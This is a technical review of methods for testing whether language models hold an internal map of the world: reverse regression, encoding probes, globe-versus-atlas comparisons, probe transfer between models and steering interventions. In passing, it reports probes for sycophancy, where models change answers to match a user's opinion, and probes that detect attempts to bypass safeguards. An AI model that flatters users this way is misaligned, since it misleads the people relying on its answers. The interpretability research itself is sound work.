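Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation. They drew points from a square, turned each point's position into 256 fixed random waves, and fed these to a small neural network. With untrained networks, a linear probe recovered the position with an R² close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. When they reversed the regression and predicted the network's activations from the position, R² leveled off near 0.2, so most of the variance in the activations had no linear relation to position.

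Training could change this without affecting the ordinary probe. At a width of 1,024, networks trained to report the position had a reverse R² of 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalized large weights. The ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. The likely reason is that reading the position from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the position into the directions with the most variance.

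The random-features argument is weaker for place names than for this simulation, where the input already contained the position. Latitude doesn't vary smoothly with spelling, so random functions of a name's letters won't generally reveal where a place is. The argument is stronger for later layers, after the model has retrieved some information about the place. If earlier layers supply a rough location in any form, a rich nonlinear expansion of it can make many maps readable. The theorem also guarantees only that good probe weights exist, not that a researcher can find them with a limited number of labeled places.

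### Predicting activations from the map

An ordinary probe goes from activations to map. Reverse R² goes the other way and measures how much of the activations' variance is a linear function of the map:

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖activation − prediction from map‖² / Σ‖activation − mean activation‖²

A map with only a few coordinates can't explain all the variance of a high-dimensional representation. If r is the number of independent coordinates, the most it can explain is the share of variance in the r largest principal components:

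ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / Σλ

Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes models with different spectra easier to compare. Kutluozen and colleagues also define spectral concentration, which measures whether the largest principal components follow the map. It is the fraction of a component's variance that the map predicts linearly, averaged over the r largest components.

These numbers can differ, as the four-place models A and B and the earlier small-map example show. In the small-map example, latitude and longitude each account for 0.5% of the variance, a direction for name length accounts for 30%, and 100 unrelated directions share the rest.

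| Activations | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 for both coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 for north–south, 0 for east–west | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small map | 1 for both coordinates | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |

Model B has a reverse R² of 0.80 although half of the map is missing, because its north–south column accounts for four fifths of the variance. The small map is complete and exact, but its reverse R² is 0.01. A researcher therefore needs the ordinary R² to see whether the map is there and the reverse R² to see how much of the representation's variance it accounts for.

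A model can still use the map when the reverse R² is low, because later layers can read a low-variance direction. A low reverse R² can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong coordinates. If a model arranges the months in a perfect circle, the numbers 1 to 12 predict its activations poorly, while the sine and cosine of the time of year predict them exactly.

### Results from image models

Kutluozen and colleagues applied these measures to pretrained image models and left language models to future work. Their main dataset consists of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions have 12 known coordinates. For DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, the ordinary R² was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for an untrained copy. The reverse R² was 0.19 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Proportionally, training therefore increased how much of the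 representation the positions occupy far more than how well a probe can read them. Even after training, the positions took up less than a third of what the ceiling allows.

Probes decoded the positions more accurately from larger models in the same family, but the positions explained less of those models' variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3, the ordinary R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A drop in reverse R² may therefore mean only that a model represents more besides the map.

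High scores should also be compared with those of an untrained network. On simple pictures of a single object, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67 and the trained one 0.11. The object's color, size and position explain most of the variation in the pixels, so a network that changes its input little scores well. Scores also depend on how these properties are coded as numbers. In two of six comparisons, a different coding reversed which network scored higher.

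In the simulation, the spectral concentration of untrained networks rose with their width, from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024. A value of 0.7 in a wide network is therefore weak evidence that training has organized the representation around the map.

### Encoding probes for language

*Beyond Decodability* applies the same reversal to models of text and speech and calls it an "encoding probe". A ridge regression predicts the activations from several sets of features at once, such as grammar, word meaning and speaker identity. The researchers then leave out one set and refit the regression. The resulting rise in unexplained variance measures what that set contributes beyond the others.

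In BERT, leaving out the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance, and leaving out the word vectors increased it more. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognize speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the activations there, which speaker identity explained almost entirely.

For place names, the feature sets could be the coordinates, country labels, type of place, word frequency and number of tokens. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.60 with all of them, 0.61 without the coordinates, 0.75 without the country labels and 0.80 without either. Then 0.01 of the variance is explained only by the coordinates and 0.15 only by the country labels. Either set can explain the remaining 0.04 of the total increase. Leaving out only the coordinates would make location look almost irrelevant,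 so it is important to report the result of removing both sets as well.

The comparison between feature sets isn't entirely fair, because a set with more columns can usually explain more. Country labels have about 200 columns and the coordinates have two. *Beyond Decodability* notes this problem and also shows that the form of the features matters, since probabilities for each speech sound predicted the activations better than a single label for the most likely sound. To make the comparison fairer, a researcher could replace the country labels with the same number of random groups of places, or add smooth functions of the coordinates to the map.

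### A model whose map is known

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) applies both directions to networks whose world is simple enough to describe exactly. A walker takes 20 steps left, right, up or down on a square grid and must finish at a given point. Small transformers receive up to eight of its moves and learn to predict the next one. In one version the walker returns to its starting point, in another it ends at one of two points, and in a third it has to avoid obstacles.

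The study compares two candidate maps, each with three numbers, so neither has an advantage in size. The world map consists of the walker's average displacement per step in the two directions and the logarithm of the number of steps taken. The other, the effective field, describes only which way the walker is likely to go next.

Right after the first attention layer, the world map predicted the activations with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, and probes recovered the world map from the activations with a held-out R² of 0.84 to 0.99 across 36 transformers. The effective field was harder to decode at this point but could be decoded almost perfectly near the output. So the best description of the representation changes from the world map to the effective field within the same network.

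The version with obstacles allows a sharper test because it has three squares from which the walker can only go up or down, with the same probabilities. These squares are indistinguishable in the effective field. The world map separates them and still explained the activations well. The study also identified the mechanism, in which the attention head gives each move a direction in activation space and averages the moves with nearly equal weights to produce the average displacement.

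The networks for different versions also had nearly the same activations at this stage, with CKA mostly between 0.95 and 0.97. For one pair of versions, CKA fell from 0.82 to 0.43 at the next processing step. The high CKA here reflects a shared map, but only the reverse regression shows that the map makes up nearly all of what CKA compares.

Sixty recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time, predicted the next move about as well. Probes could also recover the world map from their activations, but the map explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in those activations. An ordinary probe would not have revealed this difference between the architectures.

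Before computing reverse R², the researchers averaged the activations over all paths that lead to the same square in the same number of steps. This is reasonable for studying how the network arranges positions, but it raises the score by removing variation that the map can't explain. Averaging each place name over many prompts would raise the score in the same way. The researchers also didn't test the map outside the training conditions.

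### Atlas or globe?

For real places, the researcher should write down the map's coordinates, the places it covers and the layer to test before fitting any probe. Otherwise it is easy to try several maps and report the one that fits best. The researcher should also choose the rival maps before seeing the results.

Gurnee and Tegmark probed for latitude and longitude, which describe a flat atlas with a cut at the date line. A model could instead encode a globe, on which each place has three coordinates, x, y and z. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a LessWrong post, probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct for both, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Both probes worked, and the globe probe's predictions were off by 535 miles on average, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country, so the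 error over all the places would probably be larger.

Both probes can succeed because the maps overlap so much. Suppose the activations contain an exact globe and nothing else, and the places are evenly spaced along the equator from 130° west to 150° east, with a gap over the Pacific. A linear probe for longitude would then have an R² of 0.89. Llama-2-7B scored about the same, so its longitude result can't rule out a globe.

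It is easier to rule out the opposite case, that the activations contain only a flat atlas. A probe on the same equatorial places then couldn't recover the globe coordinate that separates places near 10° east from those on the far side of the Earth, because this coordinate falls equally to the east and west and so has no linear relation to longitude. An average error of 535 miles would be very hard to reach without that coordinate. The Llama-3 activations must therefore contain more than a flat atlas, but they need not contain a globe, since a general smooth code for position would support both probes just as well.

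Reverse R² distinguishes the maps more clearly. In the example with an exact globe, longitude explains only 57% of the activations' variance, while the globe coordinates explain all of it.

The date line allows another test. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a Google model that turns texts into vectors. For a stretch of longitude, they drew an axis between the vectors of places at its two ends and ranked the cities in between by their position on the axis. From Tokyo east across the Pacific to Manhattan, the ranking closely matched the true order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85 (1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse).

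On a flat atlas, the axis from Tokyo to Manhattan runs the wrong way around the world. It would reverse the order of the cities on each side of the date line, so τ could be at most about zero. The result is therefore good evidence against a flat atlas as the only source of the ranking. It is weaker evidence for a loop, because the texts included each city's country, and an axis from Japan to the United States could sort many cities by country alone.

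### Rival maps of the night sky

In the most thorough comparison of rival maps in language models, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026, *Sky sphere representation in language models*) tested seven open models with 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They put each object's name into 25 prompts about what lies near that object in the sky, then predicted its position on a sphere with a linear probe trained on all the other objects. In six of the seven models, predictions from the best layers had an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees.

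Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the sphere with a flat star chart, whose two coordinates correspond to latitude and longitude. They regressed the squared distances between objects' activations on the squared differences in each coordinate of both maps. The north–south coordinates of the two maps are nearly identical, so the regression can't separate their effects. The sphere's other two coordinates got clearly positive weights, while the chart's other coordinate, which jumps where the chart's edges meet, got a weight of zero or less.

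This is strong evidence that the eight largest components, the only ones compared, don't encode the flat chart. They also considered a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth, and found no consistent relation between that distance and the activations.

The evidence for a stored sphere is weaker. When the prompts were about other things, such as who discovered an object, the sphere almost vanished from the eight largest components and was weak even in the top 32. The prompts about neighbors lead the model to prepare the name of a nearby object, so objects with the same neighbors may get similar activations, which would be enough to produce a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also narrowed a more varied set of prompts to the types that worked best, so the scores probably overstate how prominent the sphere usually is.

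Holding out one object at a time is also a fairly easy test. A probe tested on Betelgeuse has already been trained on the positions of Rigel and of Orion, the constellation that contains both stars. Holding out a whole region of the sky would be harder.

The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Probes recovered little about the sphere from its activations, but when asked for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions.

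### Random smooth maps

A general code for position would let a probe read both an atlas and a globe, so comparing the two doesn't rule out such a code. To test for one, a researcher can probe for invented maps with the same number of coordinates and about the same smoothness.

On a globe, x, y and z are the slowest-varying functions, along with combinations of them that vary equally slowly. The next slowest are a group of five, one of which is high at both poles and low at the equator. If a probe recovers those five nearly as well as x, y and z, its success with x, y and z only shows that the model represents position smoothly. If the probe is much less accurate on the five, that would suggest that the globe coordinates have a special role.

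Within a country or continent, a researcher can compare the true map with random surfaces, made by adding waves with random directions and offsets. They can also compare it with warped versions of the true map, made by compressing some regions and stretching others. They would train probes for a few hundred of these maps, using the same places, regularization penalty and train-test split, and see where the true map ranks.

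*A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) describes a way to match smoothness by resampling real values while holding Moran's I fixed. Moran's I is a standard measure of how similar neighboring places are. The method works poorly when neighbors are extremely similar, as they are for latitude and longitude, so it is better suited to properties such as population or elevation.

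### Distances between places

A faithful map should also preserve the distances between places. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a linear probe predicted the distance between two places from their activations with an R² of only 0.20, although linear probes could read the coordinates of individual places.

This isn't evidence against a map, because distance isn't a linear function of two positions. If places are spread evenly over a square and the pairs are random, a linear probe given the exact coordinates would score zero. Moving one place east brings it closer to some partners and farther from others, so no fixed weight is right. A better test is to decode both places' coordinates and calculate the distance from them.

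The researcher should then compare true and decoded distances separately for nearby and distant pairs of places. Placing the continents correctly is enough to produce a high correlation over all pairs, but it doesn't ensure accurate distances between towns 50 km apart. Like the order of places within countries, distances between nearby places show whether the map has any detail.

Decoded distances can't show whether the model itself stretches the map, because the probe corrects the stretching. Testing this requires distances computed from the activations, as in the night-sky study. The Mantel test is a common way to test whether two tables of distances are related, and it works by shuffling the items in one table. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) examines how it behaves on pairs of unrelated variables that vary smoothly in space. Such variables can resemble each other by chance over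 large areas. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that makes this likely, so random smooth maps are a safer comparison.

### New regions

A map that covers the whole world should also work where the probe had no training examples. The tests that hold out continents show how hard this is for latitude and longitude. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same difficulty with time. Axes built from news articles correctly ordered dates that fell between the reference dates, but failed for earlier or later ones. They conclude that the axes track changes in news topics rather than a general timeline.

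With real places, such a failure may only mean that the probe relied on regional clues. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the world themselves. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) places 5,075 real cities on a flat map and identifies each by a random number, so the identifiers contain no clues to location. It also adds Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic that the models never see during pretraining.

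A researcher could test a language model in a similar way by training it further on texts about an invented region. The texts would describe which towns are near each other and where the region lies relative to real places, without giving coordinates. A probe fitted only to real places would then have to locate the new towns. To check that the probe isn't just picking up the names of nearby real places from the new texts, the researcher would train a control model on the same texts with the invented towns' names shuffled.

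## Testing whether two models share and use the map

If two models encode latitude and longitude in the same way, a probe trained on one should work on the other once a researcher has matched their axes. CKA and profile similarity are only indirect evidence of this. In the direct test, the source is the model that supplies the probe, and the target is the model that receives it:

1. Run the same general texts through both models, and fit a linear translation from the target's activations to the source's. The texts should not mention the places.
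2. Train a probe for latitude and longitude on the source's activations for a set of places.
3. Run other places through the target, translate their activations, and apply the probe without changing it.
4. Train a probe on the target itself, with the same training places as in step 2, and compare the two scores.

If the translation turns a target activation x into Mx + c, and the probe has weights w and intercept b, the transferred prediction is

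w·(Mx + c) + b

Translating the target's activations with the matrix M and then applying the source's probe w is equivalent to using a linear probe on the target with weights Mᵀw. The target's own probe could have learned the same weights, so its score is a reasonable ceiling. The test is informative because matching the two models' features doesn't use the places' coordinates. Without the translation, mismatched axes can make R² strongly negative even if the models share the map.

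Using a linear translation has some theoretical support. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models with linear output layers give the same scores on every input, an invertible linear transformation relates their final activations, plus a constant shift if the output layers have biases. The theorem assumes that the activations vary in every dimension. They also prove that if the scores only roughly agree, a linear transformation still roughly relates the final activations, with an error that depends on the output layers. Neither result covers middle layers, where researchers usually look for maps. A more practical reason to keep the translation linear is that a flexible one could compute the locations itself.

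### Keeping the items apart

Fitting the translation on the places themselves can make two models appear to agree when they don't. With 3,000 places and a target with 4,096 features, an unpenalized translation can reproduce the source's activations for those places exactly, even if the target's activations are random numbers. The transferred probe will then score as well on those places as it does on the source.

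Testing on new places removes this problem but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the target represents only which country a place is in, not where the countries are. A translation fitted on places can still learn the source's average activation for each country, which the source's probe then converts into a location. Country averages alone explain 96% of the variance in latitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, so the transfer could look excellent. Fitting the translation on general text gives it much less opportunity to learn these averages. The probe should also be trained and tested on places from different countries, so that it can't rely on country averages either.

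Text with no connection to geography causes the opposite problem. If the texts never vary along the direction that encodes latitude, the translation can't learn which direction in the other model corresponds to it. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families, using translations fitted on 600 Wikipedia sentences. They estimate that the sentences' limited coverage reduced the agreement between transferred and native probe directions by 10% to 30%. In one test on detecting malicious instructions in prompts, a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.89. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The texts for a geography test should therefore be varied, and can mention climate or food but not the test places.

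Translation quality also has to be measured on new texts. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connected RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, to the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9B. Linear translations between matching layers explained 87% of the variance on average in the data used for fitting, but on new data they explained 49% in one direction and 54% in the other. With 4,096 features and 22,400 rows, an unpenalized regression would explain about 18% of the variance in its fitting data even if the two models' activations were unrelated. Preprocessing probably also accounts for some of the gap, because the 87% comes from raw activations, where a few large columns can dominate, and the lower figures come from standardized ones.

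### Controls for transfer

A basic control is to shuffle the order of one model's texts before fitting the translation, which removes the correspondence between the two sets of activations but leaves the activations themselves unchanged. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does this for a rotation that brings a model's activations for non-English claims closer to those for English ones. The paper also applies the correct rotation at the wrong layer, to test whether any similar change to the activations would have helped.

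When Kotama and colleagues mismatched the test data after fitting their nonlinear translation, its R² fell from 0.56 to −0.59 in one direction and from 0.59 to −0.61 in the other. A well-scaled prediction with an R² of 0.56 has 56% as much variance as the true values, so pairing it with the wrong items should give an R² of about −0.56. The negative scores are therefore no stronger evidence than a drop to zero. If the data are shuffled before the fit instead, a well-chosen ridge penalty should keep the score close to zero.

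Testing probes on an untrained target measures how much transfers through the wording of the input alone. Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to several models without using any labels from the target. On an untrained network, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for four of five concepts and 0.63 for harmful content. On Mistral-7B, it ranged from 0.67 for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to 0.97 for sentiment. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.98 on attempts to bypass safeguards and 0.83 on sentiment. Both Mistral results are well above the untrained network, but only the sentiment result is good evidence that the models share something beyond vocabulary, because it also exceeds the word-count classifier.

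For places, a researcher can repeat the same steps with averaged static word vectors as the target. Probes trained directly on these vectors predict coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, so transfer to a second language model should exceed that by a clear margin. If the source model's probe scores 0.5 on both the word vectors and the second model, the two models may share only word associations.

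The strictest control removes those associations from both models. The researcher predicts each model's activations from static vectors, subtracts the predictions, and repeats the whole transfer test, including the translation, on what remains. In Llama-2-7B, probes could still partly order places within countries after Barenholtz removed both country labels and static vectors. If a probe trained on that remainder also transferred to another model, it would be good evidence that both models encode locations in a way that these static vectors don't.

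### When CKA and transfer disagree

The four-place example shows how CKA and transfer can give different results. The scores in the table below are illustrative, not measured. Each row compares one target with model A, which has a column for north–south and a smaller one for east–west. Model B has no east–west information, and model C is a copy of A with its columns stretched. The scores assume many places in the same proportions as the example and enough general text to fit the best linear translation.

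| Target | CKA with A | East–west R², target's own probe | East–west R², A's probe after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

A's probe fails on B because there is nothing for it to read. It succeeds on C because the translation undoes the stretching.

Model D arranges the four places exactly as A does, and a probe can decode longitude from either model, but the two models differ on other texts. In A, the east–west column also separates British from American spelling, much as eastern places lie closer to British spellings in GloVe. In D, that column responds only to places, and spelling has its own column, which is constant over the four places. A translation fitted on general text therefore matches A's east–west column to D's spelling column, so A's probe, applied to D through this translation, predicts the same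 longitude for every place.

Kotama and colleagues found that activations could be translated fairly well between a Pythia model and an RWKV model despite low CKA. The average CKA between matching layers was 0.05, yet linear translations explained about half of the variance in new data. They also ran the first five layers of Pythia, translated the activations once with a small neural network, and passed them through the last 27 layers of RWKV. The combined model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions was not significantly different from RWKV's own, but the combined models predicted Wikipedia text much worse than the originals. The two original models also had the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, which made translation easier.

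### Transfer between separately trained models

Recent studies of transfer use topics, sentiment and safety labels rather than place coordinates, so they can show how well the method works but not whether two models share a map of the world.

The comparison of small models that found low debiased CKA between families also tested transfer. It covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, and compared five pairs, each using 10,000 general texts and activations from nine depths. The two Llama models had an average debiased CKA of 0.61. The highest scores for pairs from different families were only about 0.2, but none of 500 shuffles produced a maximum as high as the observed one.

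With a translation fitted on the general texts, a topic probe transferred between the Llama models was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. Between Gemma and Qwen, the topic probe was 71% accurate, a toxicity probe was 64% accurate, and a sentiment probe was close to chance. A debiased CKA of 0.2 can therefore be highly statistically significant even when probes transfer poorly.

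Accuracy also depended on which texts were used to fit the translation. Fitting it on the sentiment dataset's own texts raised accuracy between the Llama models from 67% to 81%. For the topic probe between Gemma and Qwen, the same change lowered accuracy from 71% to 50%. Only one pair from different families was tested for transfer, so the poor results could be due to those two models or to the translation method.

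Larger models do much better. Alpman and Altun tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Probes transferred between two families, at least one of which was Llama or OLMo, kept 87% to 99% of the target's above-chance AUC on four tasks, including recognizing unsafe prompts and true statements. They always used the layer at 60% of each model's depth, so the results don't depend on picking the best layer.

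Probes for sycophancy transferred less well, with AUC falling from 0.78 to 0.71. The label was whether the target model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, and models often do this on different prompts. Part of the drop therefore reflects differences in the models' behavior rather than in how they encode sycophancy. Probes for places don't have this problem because a place's coordinates are the same for every model.

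Alpman and Altun also found that translations that fit the general texts more closely were worse at transferring probes. With 600 sentences, ridge regression and neural networks matched the other model's activations more closely than a rotation did, but the transferred probes had a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Ridge regression shrinks directions that vary little, because they contribute little to the overall error. In a fit on 20,000 sentences, it compressed the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter. It could easily erase a map that accounts for 1% of the variance.

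A rotation can't undo stretching, however, which is a drawback for maps because R² depends on the scale of the predictions, while AUC depends only on their order. On model C, A's probe would predict east–west positions twice as far from the mean as they should be, giving an R² of 0 despite a correlation of 1. It makes sense to try both kinds of translation and report the correlation alongside R².

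A probe can transfer successfully without pointing in nearly the same direction as the target model's own probe. On a set of mathematics problems, the transferred probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUC, although its cosine similarity with the target's own probe was only 0.13. As with probes inside one model, the directions can differ in many dimensions that hardly affect the predictions.

Failed transfer doesn't show that the information is missing. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes from Pythia-70m worked on Pythia-160m for most datasets, but not for those on code and language. Retraining the probes on the same features of the larger model restored their performance, so those features held the information and only the correspondence between the two models had failed.

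### From a base model to its successors

A model fine-tuned from another inherits its axes, so a probe may transfer without translation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each has an instruction-tuned successor and a distilled successor that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text written by its R1 model. The probes were trained on 450 prompts to recognize unsafe requests, and the safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words.

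The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the transferred probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, their AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The successors' own probes did slightly better than the transferred ones.

An angle of 35 degrees is small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the classes were round clouds of equal size, a transferred probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle. For the distilled models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, so some of the rotation probably occurred in dimensions the probes don't use.

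Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions, based on labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC, which is a good reason to test transfer directly instead of comparing angles.

The transferred probes respond partly to alarming language. A classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.73 on the original prompts, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the base models' probes. On the separate prompts, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe that relies on a superficial cue can transfer well between models if both represent that cue.

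These results support reusing probes after fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about whether separately trained models learn the same map, because each fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights.

### Does the model use the map?

To find out whether a model uses its map, a researcher can change the location in its activations and see whether the answers change accordingly. With h for the activation and u for a direction of length one, the usual intervention replaces h with

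h + αu

where α sets the size of the push. If u points north and the model uses latitude, pushing Lima about ten degrees north should make Ecuador a more likely answer to a question about its country. A larger push should move the answer farther north.

The average change in the activations per degree of latitude can be a better choice for u than the probe's weights. It comes from the reverse regression, which predicts activations from the map. Suppose one column of the activations contains latitude plus name length, and another contains only name length. The probe recovers latitude by subtracting the second column from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Pushing along those weights would also reduce the encoded name length, whereas a place farther north with an equally long name differs only in the first column.

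*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well.

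The push should be compared with pushes in random directions, because any large enough push changes some answers. The random pushes should have the same length as the real one, but even then one direction may disrupt the model much more than another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched directions by their side effect, measured as the average change in next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. In one experiment, they pushed three models toward answering "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Usama and Chang did not make this comparison when they removed probe directions.

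An early intervention on place coordinates used DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used a probe to shift the activations for city names toward or away from the cities' true locations. Shifts toward the true location improved both a classifier's prediction of the country from the last layer and the model's own prediction of the next word, while shifts away made both worse.

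This is evidence that later layers respond to the shifted directions. It is weaker evidence for a map, because moving a city toward its true coordinates may also move it toward other cities in its country. The prompt used to extract the activations asked for the city's latitude and longitude, which may have brought out information that other prompts would not.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examines spatial relations between objects, such as "above" and "behind". Interventions succeeded in 74.3% of cases overall, with a rate of 100% for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% for "behind". The study reports no interventions in random directions, so it is unclear how often one of the same size would also have changed the answers. The results also don't carry over to geography, since a model could handle the positions of objects in a sentence without having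 a map of the world.

### Failed interventions and shared use

The model could still use "behind" despite the 5% result, because an intervention can fail when the same information is available elsewhere in the model. If a model stores latitude in two directions and later layers average them, pushing one by ten degrees moves the result by only five. Later layers may also read the location again from earlier tokens, or compute the answer from the country instead of the coordinates.

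Swapping whole activations helps tell these cases apart. The researcher replaces all of Lima's activations at one layer and token position with Vancouver's. If the answers still concern Lima, the model probably gets the information from somewhere else, and pushing along the map direction there could not have worked. If the swap changes the answers but the push doesn't, the model uses something at that position other than the direction tested. Repeating both interventions across all the tokens in the name and several layers makes redundancy a less likely explanation.

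Two models can share a map that neither uses. For example, both might learn rough locations from word associations but answer questions from memorized facts. The probe could then transfer between them even if intervening on the map had no effect in either model.

To test for shared use, a researcher can translate the source's latitude direction into the target and push the target's activations along it. A push and a probe need different translations unless the two models are related by a rotation. For example, model C halves A's north–south column and doubles its east–west column, so a push of (1, 1) in A becomes (0.5, 2) in C. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), because its weights have to undo the stretching.

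Sadeghi and Becker translated both probes and pushes between their three models, using translations fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes, while the translated pushes had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own pushes. The pushes kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three met the thresholds they had set in advance for a clear classification. Some of the loss may come from the translations, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.
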